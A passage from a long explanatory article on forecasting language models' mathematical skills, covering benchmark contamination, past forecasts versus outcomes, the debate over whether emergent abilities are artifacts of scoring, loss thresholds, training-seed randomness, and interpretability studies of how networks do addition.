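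Olympiad results from the following month show a wider gap. OpenAI had reported that o3, using tools, scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, an American contest with whole-number answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that the website MathArena tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other released models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where graders mark full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 31% of the points, too few for a bronze medal. The need for proofs explains only part of the difference, because Olympiad problems are also harder than AIME problems. The systems that reached gold-medal level that month were unreleased.

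### The end of 2026

Models now solve routine calculus, and researchers test them on much harder work. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that twelve models scored above 95% on calculations in quantum field theory. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports that AI now solves, "with some regularity", problems that had defeated leading mathematicians for decades.

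### New and altered problems

A high score is evidence of a skill only if the model could not have learned the answers in advance. GSM8K's test problems have been public since 2021, and many websites have copied them. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI. The new problems matched GSM8K's in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Some models, including several from the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored little or no lower, so leaked answers do not explain their high scores.

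For GSM-Symbolic, released later that year, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. All but a few of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions. They also added clauses to problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones. Such clauses cut accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data.

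The evidence from changed names and numbers is weaker than it looked. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study with 20 of the models. Each model answered only 100 original problems, so a score of 80% had a standard error of four points. The 50 versions of each problem are also similar in difficulty, so they don't count as 50 independent tests. After allowing for this, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in only eight models. For five of those eight, the change was not significant under any of the four other prompt formats they tried. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder.

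They did not re-examine the irrelevant clauses, where the original effect was much larger. More recent models seem to cope better with those. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting text to the same 100 problems, and accuracy collapsed only for GPT-4o-mini, the small 2024 version of GPT-4o. The weakness persists on harder problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of leading models losing accuracy on contest problems after changes that left the answer the same. These examples were selected, so they show that such failures still happen but not how often.

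Leaked problems make a skill seem to arrive too early. If a model recites the answers to a share c of the test and truly solves a share a of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c) × a

A model that truly solves 72% of problems would score 80% if it had memorised 29% of the answers. That 8-point inflation is about as large as the biggest drop on GSM1k. On the invented accuracy curve used earlier to compare definitions of "acquired", the same gain would take 1.7 times as much compute, or four to five months of progress if training compute grows fourfold a year. When many answers have leaked, the score is inflated more if the true skill is low. A model that solves 10% of problems and has memorised half the answers scores 55%, and on the same curve the skill appears two years early.

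Altering test problems gives some protection against leaks. Shalyt and colleagues simulated an extreme leak by putting the original calculus problem and its answer in the prompt. GPT-4o's score rose by 27% on variants that were mathematically identical to the original, but by only 5.1% on variants with larger numbers or added letters.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Leaks make cautious forecasts look worse than they were, but they cannot explain errors of five or 24 orders of magnitude. Most of the forecasts below were too cautious. The main exception is the 2020 prediction about calculus. It was roughly right about the model size needed to match an average student, but too optimistic if it was meant to predict reliable work.

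| Skill | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding whole numbers | GPT-4 almost always right with three digits and fairly good with five | GPT-4 got 24 of 25 sums and differences right with numbers up to a trillion (2023) | Too cautious about longer numbers |
| Multiplying five-digit numbers | About 400 trillion parameters for 90% | GPT OSS 120B got 87% with numbers of up to 15 significant digits (2025) | Size more than 3,000 times too high |
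| Calculus and trigonometry | A model 10 to 100 times larger than GPT-3 would do them much as a person does | GPT-4, with about 60 times GPT-3's compute, got a middling calculus grade and 68% of trigonometric values (2023); o4-mini got 95% on standard calculus (2025) | About right for an average student; two years too early for reliable calculus |
| Word problems, 80% on GSM8K | 10^16 parameters | 70 billion parameters, one solution per problem (2023) | Five orders of magnitude too high |
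| Competition problems, 40% on MATH | 10^35 parameters | 62 billion parameters, with voting (2022) | 24 orders of magnitude too high |
| Competition problems, MATH score in June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | Odds at least 17 times too low |
| Olympiad proofs, gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Gold-medal level in July 2025 | Probability far too low |
| Very hard problems, FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
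| Riemann hypothesis | Resolved in about 2035 | Proved in November 2026 | About eight years too late |

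## Can the choice of score turn steady improvement into a sudden jump?

Several of the failed forecasts started from models that got almost nothing right. For example, seven of the eight GPT-3 models solved under 10% of three-digit subtractions, while the largest solved 94%. The skill may have appeared suddenly between one model and the next. Or the smaller models may have been getting steadily closer to the right answers, but their scores stayed close to zero because near misses earned no credit. If so, a forecaster could have predicted the skill by using a score that gave partial credit.

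### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. On a graph of score against training compute, scores for an emergent ability stay near chance up to some threshold and then rise well above chance.

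Arithmetic is one of the main examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", which lists three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. "Emerging" here means that accuracy rises above near zero. The 13-billion-parameter model still got most three-digit problems wrong.

Much of the other evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests that Srivastava and colleagues released in 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. Scores rose smoothly with model size on most tasks, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. One task with such a jump combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 began to score on it at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and LaMDA,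 a family of Google models, at about 10^23.

Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. Scores first jumped with GPT-3 or LaMDA on 25 of them, and only with PaLM on others. They were surprised that jumps were relatively rare among the arithmetic and mathematics tasks, since some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. Scores on a task called "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly.

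The scale at which one family of models learned a skill did not reliably predict the scale at which another would. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to start solving the same arithmetic problems. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, although it had fewer parameters and used less compute. Better training data may explain this, as may the fact that PaLM processes numbers one digit at a time.

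### Getting every token right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed how such a jump could arise in models that have no threshold at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as (c/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters and c and a are positive constants.
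2. The probability that the model gives the right token, p, is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L.

A number whose digits are separate tokens makes a simple example:

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens out of five, on average | Five-token answers entirely right | Ten-token answers entirely right |
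|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls at a constant rate as p rises, but exact match barely rises at first. When p is 50%, raising it by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to exact match on five-token answers. When p is 95%, the same increase adds about four points. A tester who sees only the exact-match scores might conclude that a model with p at 50% cannot do the task, although it gets half of the tokens right.

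Under the same formula, a model needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters to keep the same accuracy when the answer gets L times as long, so only larger models get longer sums right. If a is 0.5, going from one token to five takes 25 times the parameters. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives a similar rule for any answer with several parts that must all be right. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without making it steeper. The length of the answer therefore explains why small models score near zero, while the steepness of the later rise depends on how fast the loss per token falls.

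Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that errors aren't independent. A missed carry, for example, can make several digits wrong at once. If mistakes always occurred together, a model with 80% of its tokens right would get 80% of its answers right instead of 33%, and long answers would be no harder than short ones.

### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, performance on both tasks jumped suddenly with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. Only the scoring changed, so it must account for the difference, although four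 models are few for judging how smooth a curve is.

The next test kept exact match and used more problems. The lowest score above zero on a test of 2,000 problems is 0.05%. A model that gets each of five tokens right 20% of the time should solve only 0.03% of problems, so more often than not it will score zero. With larger test sets, every GPT-3 model tested did better than chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, so the assumption of independent errors seems to have been good enough here.

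The formula explains less of the improvement in three-digit subtraction, where GPT-3 improved most. Most three-digit numbers are just one or two tokens to GPT-3, so exact match multiplies few probabilities together. Even with two tokens, p itself would have to rise steeply, from at most 32% in the 13-billion-parameter model to 97% in the largest, to give the scores that Brown and colleagues reported. OpenAI had trained no model between those two sizes, so nobody can tell whether p rose gradually or suddenly over the 13-fold gap. Schaeffer and colleagues list such gaps between large models as a third reason why progress can look abrupt, along with scoring and small test sets.

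### BIG-bench and image recognition

Most other models' outputs were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues examined published BIG-bench results. They first used the BIG-bench team's measure of jumpiness, which divides the total change in a score by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. If the score rises by seven points at each of the seven steps between eight models, the total change is 49 points and the measure is 7. If it rises by one point at each of the first six steps and by 43 at the last, the total is the same but the measure is 49.

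At most five of the 39 kinds of score in BIG-bench showed possible jumps. In a separate list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under one of two scores, exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model's most probable option is correct and none otherwise. These figures fit the explanation, but they depend partly on how common each score is. If testers graded most tasks in those two ways, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

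Chance may also account for some jumps. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 ways of scoring them and 10 families of models. That gives about 88,000 combinations (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number at about a million), so a few would probably show what looks like a jump even if nothing unusual had happened.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" could test the LaMDA models more directly, because BIG-bench includes their outputs. It took the tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model gives to the correct option. If that probability rises from 30% to 45%, the model still gets no credit from the multiple-choice grade, but its Brier score improves from 0.49 to about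 0.30.

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Similarly, in networks that recognised handwritten characters, accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of sequences in which every character was right jumped.

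The image experiments show that the choice of score alone can create a jump, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have others that really are emergent.

### Does a nearly right answer count?

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for 37, even if it is closer than −2.591. Wei considered any rule for partial credit arbitrary and argued that researchers should measure what users care about, because researchers tend to improve whatever they measure. Sanmi Koyejo and the other Stanford researchers took the opposite view of a similar example. As Quanta Magazine explains, 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34,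 and it seems wrong for a score to treat them alike.

For someone doing a tax return, Wei is clearly right. ChatGPT's wrong product for 71,786 × 21,638 was within about 0.12% of the correct one, but it was useless as an exact answer. Partial credit can also reward skills other than long multiplication. A rough estimate gives the first digits of a product, and multiplying 6 by 8 gives the last digit. A model could improve steadily at both without getting better at the long multiplication needed for the middle digits.

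Different kinds of partial credit can also score the same wrong answer differently. If the correct answer is 378, then 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit, but 376 is off by 2 and 978 is off by 600. If each number is a single token, token edit distance gives neither answer any credit.

Partial credit can still be useful to a forecaster. A commenter in the forum thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* argued that giving some credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, and that examiners seldom do it for people mainly because it costs too much and they can't see the probabilities in a student's head. The commenter also predicted that progress on most tests will continue to look gradual if researchers keep using edit distance and the Brier score.

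In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty in a short time. A coach who measures the height of the jumps can predict roughly when the athlete will succeed. Barak objects that many real tasks have no obvious equivalent of height. They need several parts to go right, and we may not know what those parts are until we have solved the task.

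Wei's other reply was that some jumps remain under scores that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues had tried every score BIG-bench offered on three tasks in which the model writes its own answer, and the jump appeared with every score. Some of those scores are close to all-or-nothing, which weakens this evidence. BLEU, for instance, compares runs of up to four words in the answer and in a reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly gets a BLEU score of zero, because it contains no run of four words.

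Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers to six BIG-bench tasks and found that it fell even among models whose accuracy was flat, which supports the view that small models were improving unnoticed. But on the tasks with written answers, the loss also began to fall faster at about the point where accuracy started to rise sharply. This change was slight for modified arithmetic but large for turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. The p^L formula cannot explain it, because the formula takes the loss as given.

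### A smooth curve is not yet a forecast

A critic in the forum thread saw little achievement in finding a score that makes a known jump disappear, because anyone can turn a steadily rising curve into a straight line afterwards by choosing a suitable scale. Testers had chosen accuracy before they knew how it would change with model size, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after seeing the jump. Another commenter complained of not knowing what loss a model would need to do anything that mattered, such as new biology research. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were still unpredictable in one sense, because the paper did not explain which scores would jump or when.

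In 2023, Wei knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could predict a larger model's exact match or multiple-choice accuracy from a smooth score. The loss measurements on BIG-bench had not made that possible. Wei agreed that a successful prediction of this kind would be very significant.

For multiple-choice tests, the Stanford researchers themselves later found a reason why it is difficult. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy on twelve tests, including two of mathematics word problems and school science. They used five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they checked how closely the result rose with training compute at each stage:

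1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could write next. On a set of hard science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions.
2. Divide the probability of the correct option by the total for all the listed options. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%.
3. Mark the question right if the correct option has the highest probability. The correlations became weaker still.

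But accuracy also depends on the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% answers correctly if the three wrong options get 20% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 50%. The probabilities of the correct and wrong options both tend to rise with compute, but the total for the wrong options can vary by orders of magnitude between questions where the correct option has the same probability. These variations don't cancel out in the average, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the result.

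The Brier score did not make results easier to predict, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. It had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, so a score can evidently remove a jump without making results predictable. Tests such as GSM8K have no listed options, but the result still depends on how the right answer compares with wrong ones when a model gives its single most probable answer or a system takes a majority vote.

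### Predictions made in advance

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, objected that edit distance and loss do not measure how often a model will succeed. They kept the strict standard but measured success rates more finely, by letting a model try each problem until it got it right, up to 100,000 times. If the first success comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 0.005%. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

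They fitted curves to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion:

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first family of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Writing short programs, second family | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Answering questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from a row of emoji | 0.31% | 0.26% |

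Wei and colleagues had listed the emoji task as emergent with PaLM. A prediction about 20% too high is a good result for a skill that small models had seemed to lack entirely. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used in the fit, and its success rates were still close to zero. The experiment therefore did not test whether the curves could predict the steep part of the rise. On several other tasks, success rates grew faster than any curve of this form allows. The method also doesn't work for multiple choice, because guessing soon produces a right answer.

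More recently, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used smooth scores over a wider range in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They have a model read a good solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and record, for example, whether each token in the solution was among the model's five most probable ones. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to many of the right steps. Over an 18-fold increase in training compute, predictions of accuracy from these scores had about half the error of predictions from loss or compute.

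Patel and colleagues also guarded against choosing a score in hindsight. To predict how 18 reasoning models would rank on six difficult tests, two of them mathematics competitions, they selected a combination of scores using four of the tests and checked it on the other two. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the best single score chosen in the same way and 0.36 for loss on ordinary text. No single score was the best predictor on every test.

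## Do real thresholds remain once the score is smooth?

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump, but they left open whether some jumps are real. Later experiments suggest that some are real. Even under a smoother score, a model can stay at chance on a test while its loss falls. If two models differ only in their random starting values, one can finish training with a skill the other lacks.

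### A shared loss threshold

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test scores with the loss on general training text rather than with model size or compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and saved a copy of each for testing about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The twelve tests included MMLU, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

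Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. Finnveden had to assume this when extrapolating GPT-3's results, and here it held for models that shared their data, tokens and design. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and both versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on those four tests, so a forecaster with only their scores would have had no trend to extrapolate.

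Du and colleagues then tried two smoother scores on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option began to improve at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, summed here over all four options, improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement reflects no knowledge. A model can improve its average Brier score from 1.5 to 0.75 by giving every option 25% instead of always giving option A 100%, without learning anything about the questions. Their models did no better than 0.75 until they reached the threshold. Du and colleagues think the same objection applies to the LaMDA results, where the Brier score had removed the jumps. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance, but this estimate depends on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the score.

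The evidence for a threshold is weaker in mathematics. Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, and its problems take several steps, so small models could score near zero because they rarely get every step right. Du and colleagues also couldn't check the threshold on other families of models. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia models with copies saved throughout training, but the largest never got above chance on MMLU or GSM8K. Meta had not released such copies of its LLaMA models.

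The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Even an approximate threshold for a new family of models would be useful to a forecaster. Under the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss from 2.20 to 2.15 takes about twice the compute, so an error of 0.05 would shift a forecast by only about six months if training compute grows fourfold a year. But researchers have so far found such thresholds by training models that cross them.

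### The same model, trained 200 times

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. The seed determines a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. To make this feasible, the researchers labelled the digits' positions and had the models write the answer backwards, so that each carry came before the digit it affected.

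At the smallest sizes, no model could add the longer numbers. Once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer when the researchers varied width instead of depth, the scores split into a high group and a low group. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.) As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of runs scoring above 20% rose mostly gradually, as did the average score of those runs. So each model had either learned the skill or not, and larger models were more likely to learn it.

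The split into two groups remained under a smoother score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer. This score has no cutoff, so all-or-nothing marking can't have produced the split.

A hypothetical example shows the problem for a forecaster with one run per size. Suppose there are four sizes, each ten times the last, and the chance of learning a skill is 5%, 30%, 70% and 95%. Successful runs score 90% and the others score zero. The average score then rises smoothly: 4.5%, 27%, 63%, 85.5%. A forecaster who trains one model of each size would see one of these patterns:

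| Result of the four runs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Jump between the second and third sizes | 44% |
| Jump one size earlier | 19% |
| Jump one size later | 19% |
| A larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded | 16% |
| All succeed or all fail | 2% |

The apparent threshold could therefore move by a factor of 100 in model size through luck alone. More runs would help, but the forecaster would need 45 runs at the smallest size to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. That is feasible for a tiny model, but developers don't train their largest models that many times.

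Luck can also make a larger model look worse. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found a range of sizes over which wider models had lower average accuracy. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded.

They could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two existing ones, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They trained 80 copies of each on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's copies split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The larger model's copies all scored around 25% or higher. The group near zero had failed to learn the answer format, which is a much less interesting skill than knowing the answers. Learning the format may also explain part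 of the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found.

The loss on general training text showed no such split across 80 runs. Runs with very similar losses can therefore differ in a particular skill, which limits how precisely a loss threshold can predict any one model's behavior.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed the same randomness during ordinary training. They used ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence by finding where its last number had appeared earlier and copying what came next. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All the models with at least 160 million parameters did, but at different times, with larger ones learning it earlier on average. The probability of the right token jumped between consecutive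 saved copies of a model, which were at most 1,000 training steps apart.

They also found a cause. Just as the skill appeared, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention almost evenly over the text and began to pick out the relevant tokens. When the researchers transferred the new attention patterns of 16 heads into a copy of the model saved just before the jump, it immediately gained most of the skill. None of these tasks was arithmetic, but the experiment shows that an abrupt change in a score can come from an abrupt change inside the model.

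### How abrupt skills can give a smooth loss

If models learn skills suddenly, their overall loss might be expected to fall in steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain why it doesn't. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The power law then follows in four steps:

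1. Rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token. Suppose skill number k helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. A few skills then help often and most help rarely.
2. Suppose each token depends on one skill. If the model has that skill, its loss on the token is a. If not, the loss is b, which is higher.
3. A model with the first n skills has an average loss of a, plus (b − a) times the share of tokens that need a skill it lacks. Adding up k^−(α+1) for every k above n gives roughly n^−α / α, so the loss above a is proportional to n^−α.
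4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N. The loss above a is then proportional to N^−α, which is a power law.

Each new skill lowers the total loss so little that the steps blend into a curve. Gwern Branwen had informally described the same idea in 2021, treating the smooth loss as the sum of hundreds or thousands of S-curves. Branwen also complained that people who extrapolated the loss could not name the next ability to appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a formal version in which the model learns each skill along an S-curve instead of in a single step.

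Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each, a network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of ones and zeros had an odd or even sum. Some subtasks appeared far more often than others, following a power law. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while its total loss followed a smooth power law.

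In real text, some tokens became easy to predict at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that those tokens depend on several skills at once. This makes the theory hard to refute, since almost any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small steps. They concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also tried to identify skills by grouping tokens that would change a small model's parameters in similar ways. One group involved continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of about −1.24, which is within the method's uncertainty (at least 0.2) of the predicted −1.08.

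The theory also predicts how the loss should fall with more data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the exponent for data should be α / (α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters, so it should always be the smaller of the two. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for parameters, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 for parameters implies 0.25 for data, and the fitted value was 0.28. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

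If a skill's frequency determines when a model learns it, forecasters could predict that point from the frequency. With the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia, a skill that is useful 100 times less often would need 100 times the data and about 70 times the parameters. But nobody has a reliable count of how often integration by parts helps predict a token of web text. Repeating the same text doesn't help much, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which assumes that further passes over it add no new rare skills.

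The theory also treats skills as independent, whereas long multiplication requires addition. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order across families, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic was among the last. It may therefore be easier to predict the order in which models learn skills than when they learn each one.

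### Why larger models learn rarer skills

In the quantization model, a small network fails to learn rare skills because it lacks the capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) add in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that training on common tasks also erases what the network has begun to learn about rare ones. Each example of a rare task moves a small network's parameters slightly in the right direction, but thousands of ordinary examples push them elsewhere before the next rare one arrives. A large network has already fitted the common tasks well, so they cause only small adjustments, and progress on the rare task can accumulate.

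To test this in language models, the researchers added two invented tasks to ordinary training text, using 100 arbitrary tokens to stand for numbers. One task was to compare two numbers, and the other was modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, and varied the frequency of the tasks from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. In modular addition, only larger models trained with frequent examples could solve pairs that were not in the training data.

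Another experiment varied the spacing of the comparison examples but not their total number. Some models saw one example in every batch, and others saw 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The models learned the task less well when the gaps were long, as the explanation predicts, because they had more time to forget.

Huang and colleagues used only two very short tasks, and their largest model was small by current standards. But their result is consistent with those on MATH and GSM8K, where Minerva and TinyGSM used more mathematical training data in place of size. It also means that a developer can lower the model-size threshold for a skill by making the skill more common in the training text.

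### Addition inside a small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network does modular addition. The network added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

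A smoother score would have given no warning, because the loss on unseen pairs also stayed high until the change. The warning signs were inside the network. It had learned to treat the numbers as positions on a circle, much as a clock face turns nine o'clock plus five hours into two o'clock:

1. It converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. Adding 113 to a number then brings it back to the same point on the circle.
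2. It combines the two inputs with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a matching one for the sine.
3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of w. With any one value of w, some wrong answers score almost as highly as the correct one, but they are different answers for each value, so the correct answer has the highest total.

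When the researchers removed those five frequencies from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

They used this knowledge to define two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before a visible jump. One is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies, and the other is its loss when it can use everything else. Both changed steadily before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network first memorised its training examples, then gradually built the circular method while keeping the memorised answers, and finally discarded those answers. Accuracy jumped in this last phase, when the general method was already in place.

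### Addition in language models, and longer numbers

Language models seem to add in a messier way. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that each favour certain answers. One neuron, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and most strongly favours tokens such as 5, 05 and 005. Combined, such rules can be accurate. For 47 + 38, a rule favouring answers in the eighties and another favouring answers ending in 5 together pick out 85.

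Anthropic researchers reported a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When it added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. Such a mixture could explain why ChatGPT's answer to 71,786 × 21,638 was right at both ends but wrong in the middle, though outsiders can't inspect its calculations to check.

Networks trained specifically on addition can be more orderly. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one per digit, and use different methods at different positions.

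None of these methods automatically extends to longer numbers. A rule for answers in the eighties doesn't help with a 20-digit sum, and a network with a separate stream for each digit has had no training on positions beyond the longest numbers in its data. A person who knows how to carry, by contrast, can repeat the same step for any number of columns. The internal evidence therefore fits the "weak scaling" view that larger models mainly get better at the kinds of sums in their training data.

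But Zhao and colleagues' experiment shows that some networks learn a method that works beyond the training range, at least for five more digits and with helpful labels. Accuracy at the training lengths isn't enough to identify those networks. In their counting task, every one-layer model was nearly perfect at the lengths it had trained on and failed at twice that length. To predict performance on 40-digit sums, a forecaster therefore has to test long sums directly, preferably on models from several training runs.

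### Could internal measurements give advance warning?

In modular addition, the measures that Nanda and colleagues tracked began to change thousands of training passes before the jump. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, researchers usually work out such measures from the finished network and then apply them to copies saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track because they had already seen which ones the trained network used.

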